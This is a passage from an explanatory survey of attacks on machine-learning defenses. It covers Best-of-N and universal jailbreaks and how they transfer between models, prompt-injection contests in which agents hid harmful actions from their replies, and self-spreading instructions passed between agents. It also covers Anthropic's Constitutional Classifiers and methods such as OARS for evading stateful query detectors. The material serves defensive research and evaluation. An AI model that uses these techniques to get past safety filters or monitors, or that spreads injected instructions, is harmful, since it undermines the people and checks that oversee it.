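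Accuracy falls further if the attacker knows the noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) used the same noise to build and test the attack, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. It cites a similar test from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), in which accuracy fell to 16.8%.

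Liu and colleagues also point to a possible problem with the 67% figure. Lucas and colleagues describe the noise added at the start as DiffPure's only random part, but the usual diffusion process also adds noise at each denoising step. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a defense of this kind kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the starting noise, and lost most of it when the attacker knew all the noise. If Lucas and colleagues fixed only the starting noise, the defense that scored 67% was still partly random.

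Fresh noise therefore seems to help DiffPure against an attacker with one try. The best attacks leave it with about 43% accuracy when the noise is unpredictable and about 24% or less when the attacker knows it, though these figures come from different set-ups. Yuezhang and Wei count only the robustness that remains with known noise as genuine and attribute the rest to gradient masking. This seems too strict for a single try, because an attacker can't know noise that the defense draws after receiving the image. They also found that attacks built for two different noise patterns had an average correlation of only 0.08, so a change that works well against one pattern is poorly suited to another.

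Most of this advantage disappears if the attacker can retry. Wang, Fu and colleagues (*DiffHammer*, 2024) warn that testing a single random draw underestimates the risk from an attacker who resubmits. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (*DiffBreak*, 2024) counted an attack as successful if any of several draws led to an error, and robustness fell below 17.19%. *Keep It Real* (2025) estimates a worst case of 14.1% for a weaker diffusion defense, which sometimes erred on images it otherwise classified correctly.

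Researchers disagree about whether to count such lucky draws. Du and colleagues object that a test which stops at the first error overstates the attack. When they reran *DiffAttack* and checked each resulting image with 50 draws, accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the published 46.88%. Kassis and colleagues respond to this kind of test by arguing that real attackers can benefit from a lucky draw. A login system may block someone after ten failures, but a spam or phishing filter that keeps no record of earlier queries allows unlimited retries. A tester should therefore count as many draws as the real system would allow.

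Combining several draws helps DiffPure only partly. When Du and colleagues used 50 copies per image instead of one, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 89.00% to 93.33%, but accuracy on attacked images fell from 45.69% to 42.75%. As in the voting example, it fell because the attack had already made the wrong answer more likely for many images. Kassis and colleagues found that a majority vote made DiffPure somewhat more robust, but they then designed an attack that defeated it even with the vote by changing neighboring pixels together.

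Lucas and colleagues also advise anyone who publishes a randomized defense to test a deterministic version alongside it. For DiffPure, this advice has held up better than their claim that the randomness was unnecessary.

### Language models that sample their answers

Language models' outputs are usually random even without a defense. The models assign a probability to each possible next token and draw one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, a model that has refused a request many times may still comply on the next try.

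In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack. A program makes random changes to a forbidden request, such as scrambling letters or switching capitals, and sends each version to the model until it gives a harmful answer or the program has made N attempts. The program doesn't use earlier refusals to choose later changes. They tested 159 requests and had people review the answers that an automated judge flagged.

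Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording. The attack succeeded on 41% of them with 100 altered versions per request, and on 78% with 10,000. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 50% with 100 versions, which cost $9 for the whole run, and on 89% with 10,000. Newer models have since replaced these, so the percentages are dated, but the effect of the number of attempts on the success rate remains relevant.

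#### Would removing the model's randomness stop the attack?

Fixing the noise stops the Nag Factor because the attacker keeps sending the same input. Similarly, Hughes and colleagues found that sending the plain requests 500 times at temperature 0 hardly increased success. But their attacker can change the wording, which gives the model a new input each time.

The full attack still worked on every model at temperature 0, though its success rate was lower than at temperature 1, by between 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the useful variation therefore came from the attacker's changes to the requests. At temperature 1, 500 altered requests succeeded about 3.5 times as often as 500 unaltered ones on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22 times as often on GPT-4o.

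The model's randomness limits an attacker who needs harmful answers repeatedly. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted successful text prompts at temperature 1, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time on average. At temperature 0, most prompts either kept working or kept failing. Someone running an automated service on a jailbroken model would therefore have to keep retrying or find a more reliable prompt.

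#### How success grows with attempts

The formula 1 − p^N also applies here, but requests differ in difficulty. Let s be the probability that one randomly altered version of a request succeeds. The attack success rate (ASR) within N attempts, counted per request, is then

$$\text{ASR}(N) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{requests}}\big[\,1-(1-s)^N\,\big]$$

As a made-up example, suppose half the requests have s = 10% and the other half have s = 0.01%. After 100 attempts, nearly all the easy requests have succeeded but only 1% of the hard ones, for a total of about 50%. The total then grows slowly because mostly hard requests remain, reaching 82% after 10,000 attempts. If every request instead had the average s of about 5%, 100 attempts would succeed on 99.4% of them.

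Hughes and colleagues fitted their results with a power law:

$$-\log \text{ASR}(N) = a\,N^{-b}$$

The constants a and b depend on the model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply a b of about 0.28, so making ten times as many attempts roughly halves the left side of the equation. Curves fitted to 1,000 attempts predicted the success rates of text attacks at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were too low for the models on which the attack eventually succeeded most often.

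In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that any fixed power law holds. Biroli attacked five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. The exponent for the share of unbroken requests rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. This means that doubling the attempts broke about 7% of the remaining requests at first, but about three quarters of them later.

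Biroli's alternative assumes that request difficulty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. When fitted to at most 100 altered versions per request on two Qwen models, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 versions to within a factor of about 1.2. A rival formula from Feng and colleagues (2026) was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. Halder and colleagues (2026) reported that success eventually speeds up from a power law to an exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. Once only the hardest request is left, the average follows that request's (1 − s)^N, which is exponential. A tester could then mistake an effect of the request list for a property of the model.

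These results are better evidence of the shape of the curve than of how much harm the models would do. When people checked a sample of answers from one model, they considered only 14% of those flagged by Biroli's main automated judge to be harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The stricter judge gave lower success rates, but Biroli's formula still predicted their growth well.

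#### What counts as an attempt

An attacker can vary the prompt, ask for several answers to the same prompt, or do both. If p is now the probability that one answer to a particular altered prompt is harmful, N prompts with M answers each give

$$\text{ASR}(N,M) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{requests}}\Big[\,1-\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}[(1-p)^M]\big)^N\Big]$$

Biroli found that additional answers help about as much as additional prompts while M is small, and less after that. If an alteration works badly, asking for hundreds of answers to the same prompt is a poor use of queries. A thousand different prompts can therefore give a different success rate from ten prompts with a hundred answers each, even though both count as a thousand attempts.

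With a fixed prompt and a deterministic model, a thousand attempts all produce the same response. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends counting the distinct responses. It also measures effort by reporting the expected number of queries to the first success. If 4 of 100 recorded attempts succeeded and the attempts are put in random order, the first success comes on average at position (100 + 1)/(4 + 1), or about 20.

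In Biroli's model, for the same typical difficulty, an AI model whose requests vary widely in difficulty does worse against a few attempts but better against very many, because some requests remain extremely hard. This resembles the choice between model A, whose errors are concentrated on a few inputs, and model B, whose errors are spread evenly. A developer who expects persistent attackers may do better to make the most dangerous requests extremely hard than to make all requests equally hard.

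## What if one attack works on many inputs or many models?

The standard metric lets the attacker run a new search for every input. A universal attacker searches for one perturbation or prompt and reuses it on every input. The resulting inputs are correlated because they share that part, but the rest of each input can differ, unlike in the test set attack, which repeats a whole input.

In the standard metric's notation, the best result a universal attacker can achieve is on the left below, and the standard robust error is on the right.

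$$\max_{\delta \in S}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y\big)\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\;\mathbf{1}\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y\big)\Big]$$

The left side can never be larger, because an attacker who may choose a new change for each input can always use the single change δ that works on the most inputs, and switch to another wherever it fails. The gap can be very wide. If every input had a harmful change of its own but no change worked on two inputs, the right side would be 100% and the left side close to zero.

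The universal attacker is therefore weaker in theory, but only has to run the search once. The token search of Zou and colleagues takes about 256,000 queries to find a string for one request, so separate searches for 1,000 requests would take 256 million. A joint search over 25 requests tests each candidate string on up to 25 of them, which takes at most 6.4 million queries. If the resulting string also works on new requests, each of those takes one query. People who can't run the search themselves can copy the string from a website.

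### Ten prompts and ten requests

Suppose a tester tries ten jailbreak prompts on each of ten forbidden requests, and 10 of the 100 combinations succeed. The successes could be spread out, with each prompt working on a different request, or one prompt could work on all ten requests and the others on none.

| Measure | Each prompt works on one request | One prompt works on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average success over all combinations | 10% | 10% |
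| Requests that fall to at least one prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Requests that fall to the best single prompt | 10% | 100% |
| Average attempts to get all ten answers | 55 | 14.5 |

The two cases differ only in the coverage of the best single prompt and in the attacker's effort, which depends on that coverage. If the attacker tries the prompts in random order, it takes 5.5 attempts on average to find the one that works. An attacker who starts afresh each time needs ten such searches if the successes are spread out, but if one prompt is universal, the attacker needs only one search and then nine more attempts.

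A defender could also stop every success in the right-hand column by blocking the one universal prompt, but would have to block ten prompts to stop every success in the other column.

### One change for most photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one small change that would alter the label of most photographs. Their algorithm goes through a set of images, keeping a running total of the change. When the total fails to alter an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would, adds it, and pulls the total back within the size limit. It makes further passes until the total alters the labels of enough images.

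They used 10,000 training images and limited the changes to 10 on the 255-level pixel scale. The resulting changes altered between 78% and 94% of the labels when added to 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. A change computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, still altered more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

This attack suits someone who will accept any error, because most of the altered photographs ended up in a few dominant classes that the attacker had not chosen. Training against such changes helped only a little. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained one network on images with universal changes added, a newly computed change still changed the network's label for 76% of images, down from 94%.

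For language models, a result from Zou and colleagues seems to contradict the inequality. On Llama 2, searching separately for each of 100 harmful requests found a working string for 56% of them. A single string, found by searching over 25 requests jointly, worked on 88% of those 25 and on 84% of 100 new requests.

The inequality applies to the best attacks that exist, but these figures come from limited searches. If one string works on 84% of a set of requests, at least 84% of them have a string that works. Unless the other set of requests was much harder, the separate searches must have missed many successful strings. A tester who wants the worst case for each request should therefore also try the best universal strings on every request.

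### Transfer to other models

An attack transfers if it also works on a model other than the one the attacker used to find it. Attackers who cannot see inside their target can therefore look for attacks on a substitute model, and using several substitutes improves their chances. In an experiment Goodfellow presents in his lecture, a fifth network had at most 6% accuracy on images made to fool four others at once.

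Universal changes to photographs also transferred, but less reliably. The change computed for the VGG-19 network altered between 54% and 74% of the labels given by five other networks, and the one computed for GoogLeNet altered between 39% and 46%.

Zou and colleagues tested transfer to commercial chatbots in 2023 by searching for a string on open models, then sending it with 388 harmful requests. The string worked on 47% of the requests with GPT-3.5, 29% with GPT-4 and 2% with Claude 2. When they tried up to four strings on each request, the rates rose to 87% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for GPT-4 but stayed at 2% for Claude 2. An attacker with a short list of strings falls between the two sides of the inequality, because they can choose among a few strings for each request but don't search for new ones. Searching longer on the open models sometimes made transfer worse, apparently because the string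 became too specialized.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that transfer depends on how strongly the jailbreak works on the first model and how similarly that model and the target represent text internally. They increased transfer by training the first model to imitate the target's answers to harmless prompts. An attacker could train a model to imitate a commercial chatbot in the same way, sending the chatbot only harmless prompts until the jailbreak was ready.

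Attacks still often fail to transfer between models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, found that the most transferable attack it compared succeeded about 43% of the time on average. Attacks that use a general strategy or several rounds of conversation were among the most effective across models.

#### How much do two models need to share?

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models to test whether the same jailbreaks work on different models. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then made two safety-trained versions of each of these 75 base models, using the same training examples in a different order. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each pair of models, they compared how often each prompt got a response other than a refusal.

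| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Chance that a prompt which reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

An attack works reliably if it succeeds at least nine times in ten. Two models built on the same pretraining run break on nearly the same prompts. Repeating pretraining on the same data changes which prompts work almost as much as changing the data does. Even when a run was repeated with the same random seed on different hardware, the correlation between the two runs was only 0.844.

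The best attack differed between models more often than these correlations suggest. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most successful on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. A ranking of attacks on one model is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another.

But an attacker doesn't need the very best attack. The 10% of prompts that worked best against one model broke a model from another training run only about 7% less often. Training a new model from scratch would change the ranking of strong attacks but wouldn't stop most of them.

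The largest of these models had 1 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for commercial models. The automated judge also missed many refusals. By its count, the models failed to refuse 53% of the time on average, but Chang and colleagues lowered this estimate to 28% after checking a sample by hand. The difference between shared and separate runs also appeared in the human labels.

#### Evidence from public contests

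Two contests in attacking AI agents give a better idea of how widely one attack can work on commercial models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that one prompt injection caused violations in 58%, 50% and 45% of the tested behaviors on three Gemini models, and in 33% on each of Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the later contest, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In nearly all of the 41 scenarios, they had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. Success per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet one family of attacks worked in 21 of the scenarios and on nine of the models. As in the ten-by-ten example, the average success rate can be low even when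 one attack works widely.

Dziemian and colleagues warn that the contest may overstate how well attacks transfer between models, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. They also published 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed commercial models.

### Attacks that agents pass on

Agents built on the same model have the same weaknesses, and many of them now exchange messages and files. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "cascading infection" for malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent. It credits Lee and Tiwari (2024) with the term "prompt infection" for instructions that make each agent pass them on. Such instructions spread far only if they work on every new agent they reach.

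In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They planted the text in the first agent's instructions, so their experiments measure how well the text spreads, not how easily an attacker can compromise the first agent. In one set-up, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages, and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. A language model wrote and revised the texts over many rounds, keeping those that spread best. The texts told agents to carry out an action, such as running an install script from an unknown source, and to copy the text into their files.

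After the first meeting, infection rates stayed roughly constant down the chain, mostly because the texts included instructions to copy them word for word. About 88% of infected agents saved the text in the file that holds their standing instructions, and these agents infected the next one 55% of the time. The other 12% saved it elsewhere and infected the next agent only 17% of the time, often because they never mentioned the text again. Overall, the infection spread in about half of the meetings.

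If each meeting spreads an infection with probability p, the number of infected agents tends to grow when each one meets more than 1/p others. At p = 0.5, that means more than two. Some agents may run on models that resist the text, however. If an infected agent meets k others and a share h of them is immune, the average number of new infections is

$$k\,p\,(1-h)$$

With five meetings and p = 0.5, the infection dies out once more than 60% of the agents are immune. If every agent in the network uses the same susceptible model, none are immune and the infection can spread.

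Susceptibility varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the text even when its own instructions included it, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a separate test with teams of six coding agents, a text promoting AI dominance over humans spread on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not on the two Claude models or GPT-5.4. Texts promoting harmless causes, such as whale conservation, spread more widely.

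Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped almost all infections, even when Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved new texts to get past it. That is encouraging, but defenses against prompt injection that also relied on added instructions seemed just as effective until Nasr and colleagues attacked them with a stronger search.

Text also spread less easily in more realistic conditions. On a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the same method produced no text that kept spreading through posts alone. A version whose install script overwrote the agent's instructions spread moderately well on one model. On the real Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at spreading, but none was very successful.

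Other papers project larger outbreaks from measured success rates. *AgentWorm* (2026) assumes that every agent has five contacts per cycle and multiplies this by the attack's success rate. This gives 4.2 new infections per infected agent for MiniMax-M2.5, where the attack succeeds 84% of the time, and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, where it succeeds 40% of the time. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) models agents that talk in random pairs and can recover. In this model, infection keeps rising if an infected agent's chance of infecting a healthy one is more than twice its chance of recovering. Both results describe uniform, simulated populations, not actual outbreaks.

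### A defense aimed at universal jailbreaks

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks that extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain. They reason that an occasional success would be of limited use to a non-expert trying to make such a weapon, who would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

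The defense uses separate language models as filters. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the chatbot's output as it is written and can stop the reply partway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty program and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high on a checklist of relevant details as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which showed a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions.

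Whether this means there was no universal jailbreak depends on the threshold. Nine reports answered more than six questions at half the usual detail. The definition restated in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) requires success on only "a majority" of queries, which those nine reports achieved. But Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring answers relied on harmless-sounding rewordings or sheer length, and were less useful than their scores implied. When they required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions.

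The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, this version covered only chemical weapons, and the bounty participants never attacked it. Their thousands of hours of testing were on the prototype.

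The successor that Cunningham and colleagues describe combines the two. It evaluates each reply alongside the prompt, because attackers had hidden harmful content in code words that made sense only in context. A detector that uses very little compute checks the chatbot's internal activity on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. On a month of real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

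Testers spent about 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to attack this system, this time with eight questions. They found one attack that got the system to answer more than five questions at half the usual detail, and none that got it to answer all eight. But people have found universal jailbreaks for several earlier versions of the classifiers, in some cases with considerable effort and automated tools.

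Cunningham and colleagues call the new system the most robust they tested, at 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. But the new rate is based on one discovery in 198,000 attempts, which is little evidence for a rate. At the old rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

Filters also protect only the traffic that passes through them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were inactive for 133 million exchanges with contractors. An attack in those exchanges would not have needed to get past the filter, let alone be universal.

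### When one answer is enough

Some attackers need to succeed only once, for example to steal one file, so a defense that stops only universal attacks doesn't stop them. A single technique can also harm a developer. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique led the US government to impose export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. Anthropic responded with a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

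For weapons, Sharma and colleagues answer this objection with a simple model of a project that has N steps. Based on their most successful participant, they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If every step requires one and the steps are independent, the chance of getting them all is

$$0.6^N$$

The attacker's chance of completing every step is 60% for one step, 8% for five and 0.6% for ten. By this reasoning, a defense that stops universal jailbreaks gives strong protection against long projects but little against a harm that needs only one answer. Sharma and colleagues present the model as an illustration, and its result depends heavily on how persistent the attacker is. If retries raised the chance of success at each step to 95%, the attacker would complete all ten steps 60% of the time.

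The bounty results also show how far someone might get without a universal jailbreak. If answers with half the usual detail are counted, four reports contained an answer to the hardest of the ten questions, and more than thirty contained an answer to the easiest. No report answered every question, but a group that pooled its reports would have had some answer to each. An expert who already knows most of the process may need only one or two missing steps, and can check the answers. For such a person, the share of questions that at least one attack can answer is a better measure of danger than the share answered by the best single attack.

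## Does it help if the defense remembers earlier queries?

An attacker can reuse a known mistake or a universal prompt for as long as a fixed model is in use. Goodfellow describes a simple countermeasure, the memorization defense, in which the classifier stores every input it receives and abstains, or declines to answer, if it receives the same input again.

Against the test set attack, this keeps the error rate at or below r, the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs. A new input causes an error with probability r, and a repeated one causes none. If a share u of the attacker's queries are new, the expected error rate is

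$$\tilde r = u\,r \;\le\; r$$

With r = 2% and 10,000 queries, an attacker who keeps resending the first mistake causes one error, compared with about 9,951 without the defense. An attacker who sends only new inputs causes about 200. In some products the abstentions do little harm. For example, a spam filter can mark a message as spam whenever it abstains.

If the model has to answer, it can return a random class for repeated inputs. With ten classes, an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer then gets it 10% of the time. This version doesn't help against an attacker who accepts any wrong answer, because a random answer is wrong 90% of the time. Neither version affects an attacker who needs the model to err only once, because finding a first error doesn't require repeating an input.

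Goodfellow presents the defense only as a demonstration because it is easy to get around. An attacker can get past a check for exact duplicates by changing each copy slightly. The simulated spammer of Goldwasser and colleagues, for example, altered one pixel per copy. The defender can also reject near-copies, but will then reject more harmless queries. Even exact matching rejects some. If one legitimate email goes to two people and both ask the server whether it is spam, the server abstains on the second request.

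An attacker with white-box access can collect 10,000 different inputs that cause mistakes in advance, then send each one once. At r = 2%, collecting them takes about 500,000 ordinary inputs. The error rate in the attack is 100%, and the defense never finds a match.

### The trail a search leaves

Most later work on defenses with a memory concerns a different attacker, who wants a small harmful change to one chosen image and can only send queries. Without the model's parameters, they have to estimate the gradient by trying points near the current image x. A common estimate is

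$$\nabla_x L \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i$$

Here each uᵢ is a random direction, σ is the distance moved in that direction, and L is the loss computed from the model's answer. Directions that raise the loss get more weight in the sum. The estimate is accurate only if σ is small, so the n queries are nearly identical images. The attacker then takes a small step and repeats the process from the new image, which is also close to the last one.

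If the model returns only a label, the attacker needs even more queries, because they must estimate each value of L from the labels of additional nearby copies. NES, a widely used attack of this kind, uses 4 directions with 50 copies each by default, or 200 queries per step.

Earlier detectors had examined each image separately for signs of tampering, and most had failed. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for this trail instead. Harmless users rarely send long runs of nearly identical images, but an attacker's search depends on them. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of photographs.

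### The parts of a stateful defense

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) describe the parts these defenses share. A feature extractor turns each query into a short description that should change only slightly when the image does. A query store holds the descriptions of earlier queries. A similarity rule measures the distance between the new description and the stored ones. If the distance is below a threshold, the defense takes an action, such as rejecting the query. Otherwise the classifier answers as usual.

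| Part | Chen and colleagues | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | A neural network trained to give altered copies of an image similar descriptions | 50 hashes of short runs of pixel values |
| Query store | One per account | One for all users, emptied about once a day |
| Similarity rule | Average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries | More than 25 hashes in common with one earlier query |
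| Action | Ban the account | Reject the query |

Chen and colleagues assumed that accounts cost something, perhaps because each needs a credit card or phone number, so they measured the defense's success by the number of accounts an attacker would lose. They set the threshold so that the defense would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images. On CIFAR-10, the label-only version of NES needed about 325,200 queries and 6,377 accounts to produce one adversarial image. Another attack, which follows the boundary between two classes, needed 14,720 queries and 288 accounts. Each account lasted about 51 queries, the fewest possible under a rule that compares a query with 50 earlier ones.

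They also designed query blinding, an attack on their own defense. The attacker alters each query so that it looks different to the detector but should get the same answer from the classifier. The best version used a neural network to alter the queries. It succeeded 76% of the time and needed 97 accounts on average.

Li and colleagues object that attackers can create fake accounts in bulk. The defense also clears an account's history after each detection, so a persistent attacker can continue from a new account. In their test on CIFAR-10, the defense flagged under 2% of the attack queries, and attackers who kept switching accounts succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time.

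Blacklight compares each query with those of every user, so switching accounts doesn't help an attacker. It first rounds pixel values to coarse steps, which removes many tiny changes. It then moves a window along the image, 20 or 50 values at a time, and computes a hash of each segment. A hash is a number calculated from data. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from it to the data, and any change to the data produces an unrelated number. A small alteration to the image affects only the segments that contain it, so most hashes stay the same. The defender mixes a secret random value into the hashes to stop attackers from computing them. Looking up matching hashes is fast, so Blacklight can keep a large store of them.

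Li and colleagues ran five attacks on four image datasets, allowing up to 100,000 queries per attack. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within the first seven queries, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded.

That 0% is less impressive on some datasets than on others. In 7 of the 20 combinations of attack and dataset, fewer than half of the attacks would have finished within 100,000 queries even without Blacklight. But on CIFAR-10, the typical attack on an undefended model took between 760 and 6,447 queries, so Blacklight stopped attacks that would have worked.

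Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about Blacklight. Some shifted, rotated or added noise to their queries. Blacklight detected every attack that reached its goal, in the sense that it flagged each one at some point before the end. Li and colleagues themselves argue that one detection doesn't stop a persistent attacker, so the tests don't show how many of these attacks would have succeeded if Blacklight had rejected the queries it flagged. Another attacker paused at each rejection and resumed after the store was next emptied. When the store was emptied once a day, the fastest such attack took about three years.

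### What a rejection reveals

An attacker learns from every rejection that the last query was too close to an earlier one. Chen and colleagues had foreseen this kind of leak in their own design, where an attacker could send a batch of images and see whether the account was banned. They estimated that the attacker would learn at most about 5.6 bits per banned account (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question) and that a useful attack would take thousands of accounts. They also suggested delaying bans so that attackers couldn't tell which query had triggered them.

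Rejecting queries instead of banning accounts makes it much easier for an attacker to learn what the defense detects. Blacklight's response to each query reveals whether it was too similar to an earlier one, and the attacker keeps the account. Feng and colleagues used this leak to build a general attack strategy called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). The attacker uses rejections to learn how far apart queries must be to pass unnoticed, then runs an existing attack with that spacing and replaces any query that the defense still rejects. The attacker doesn't need to know which defense is running.

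Feng and colleagues added OARS to six attacks and allowed each up to 100,000 queries. The table shows one of the most successful attacks for each combination of defense and data. PIHA resembles Blacklight but uses a different image hash, and IIoT-SDA protects a malware classifier. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Defense | Data | Attack | Success without OARS | Success with OARS | Queries with OARS |
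|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | NES | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | NES | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | Square | 29% | 99% | 191 |
| PIHA | ImageNet | SurFree | 0% | 100% | 1,892 |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware | QEBA | 0% | 100% | 675 |

Some of the improvement comes just from continuing after a rejection. The attacks without OARS stopped at the first rejection, which made them easy to defeat. On CIFAR-10 with Blacklight, replacing rejected queries raised the success rate of SurFree, which searches in random directions, from 0% to 79%. Adjusting the spacing as well added only two percentage points. NES needs many close queries to estimate a gradient, so replacing rejected queries did not help it, but adjusting the spacing raised its success rate from 0% to 99%. IIoT-SDA was already weak, since SurFree succeeded against it 91% of the time without OARS.

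Feng and colleagues beat the fourth defense they tested, that of Chen and colleagues, without using OARS. They spread ordinary attacks over several accounts and succeeded at least 98% of the time, using between 2 and 21 accounts on average. Chen and colleagues had counted hundreds or thousands. Each account still lasted about 50 queries, but the attacks now needed fewer queries, partly because some of them used the model's scores or accepted any wrong label.

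Blacklight made attacks more expensive, but not by much. NES needed about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 model and about 1,500 with Blacklight. Commercial image services charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries at the time, so the extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest extra cost in the study was about $18 per image.

Feng and colleagues also tried to repair the defenses. They made Blacklight's threshold stricter, which raised its false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time because the attacks automatically spaced their queries further apart. When they combined Blacklight with PIHA, one attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

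A defender could hide the leak by returning random labels instead of rejections, but Feng and colleagues expect attackers to recognize random answers by their distribution. Random labels can also cause the errors the attacker wants, as in Goodfellow's version without abstention. If someone sends the same photograph twice and the defense returns a random label the second time, that label is probably wrong even though the image is unaltered.

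### Catching attacks without rejecting ordinary users

A stricter threshold catches attack queries that are further apart, but it also flags more harmless images that happen to be similar. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) give a formula for this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Their attacker adds random noise δ of standard deviation β to each of the d numbers in an image. The detection rate αᵈᵉᵗ is the probability that the defense flags the noisy copy. The false alarm rate αᶠᵖ is the probability that two unrelated harmless images count as similar.

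Let τ be the threshold, and let M be the average distance between two harmless images. The feature extractor may stretch or shrink distances, but only by factors between K_L and K_U. The defense can then flag the noisy copy only if the length of δ is at most τ/K_L. It also flags any two harmless images closer together than τ/K_U. Because harmless images are M apart on average, a false alarm rate of αᶠᵖ limits how large the threshold can be:

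$$\tau \;\le\; \frac{K_U\,M}{1-\alpha^{fp}}$$

Combining the two conditions gives a ceiling on detection:

$$\alpha^{det} \;\le\; F_d\!\left(\Big(\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha^{fp}}\Big)^{2}\right)$$

F_d(z) is the probability that the squares of d independent standard normal variables add up to at most z. The ceiling falls when the attacker uses more noise or when the defender demands fewer false alarms. It rises when harmless images are further apart.

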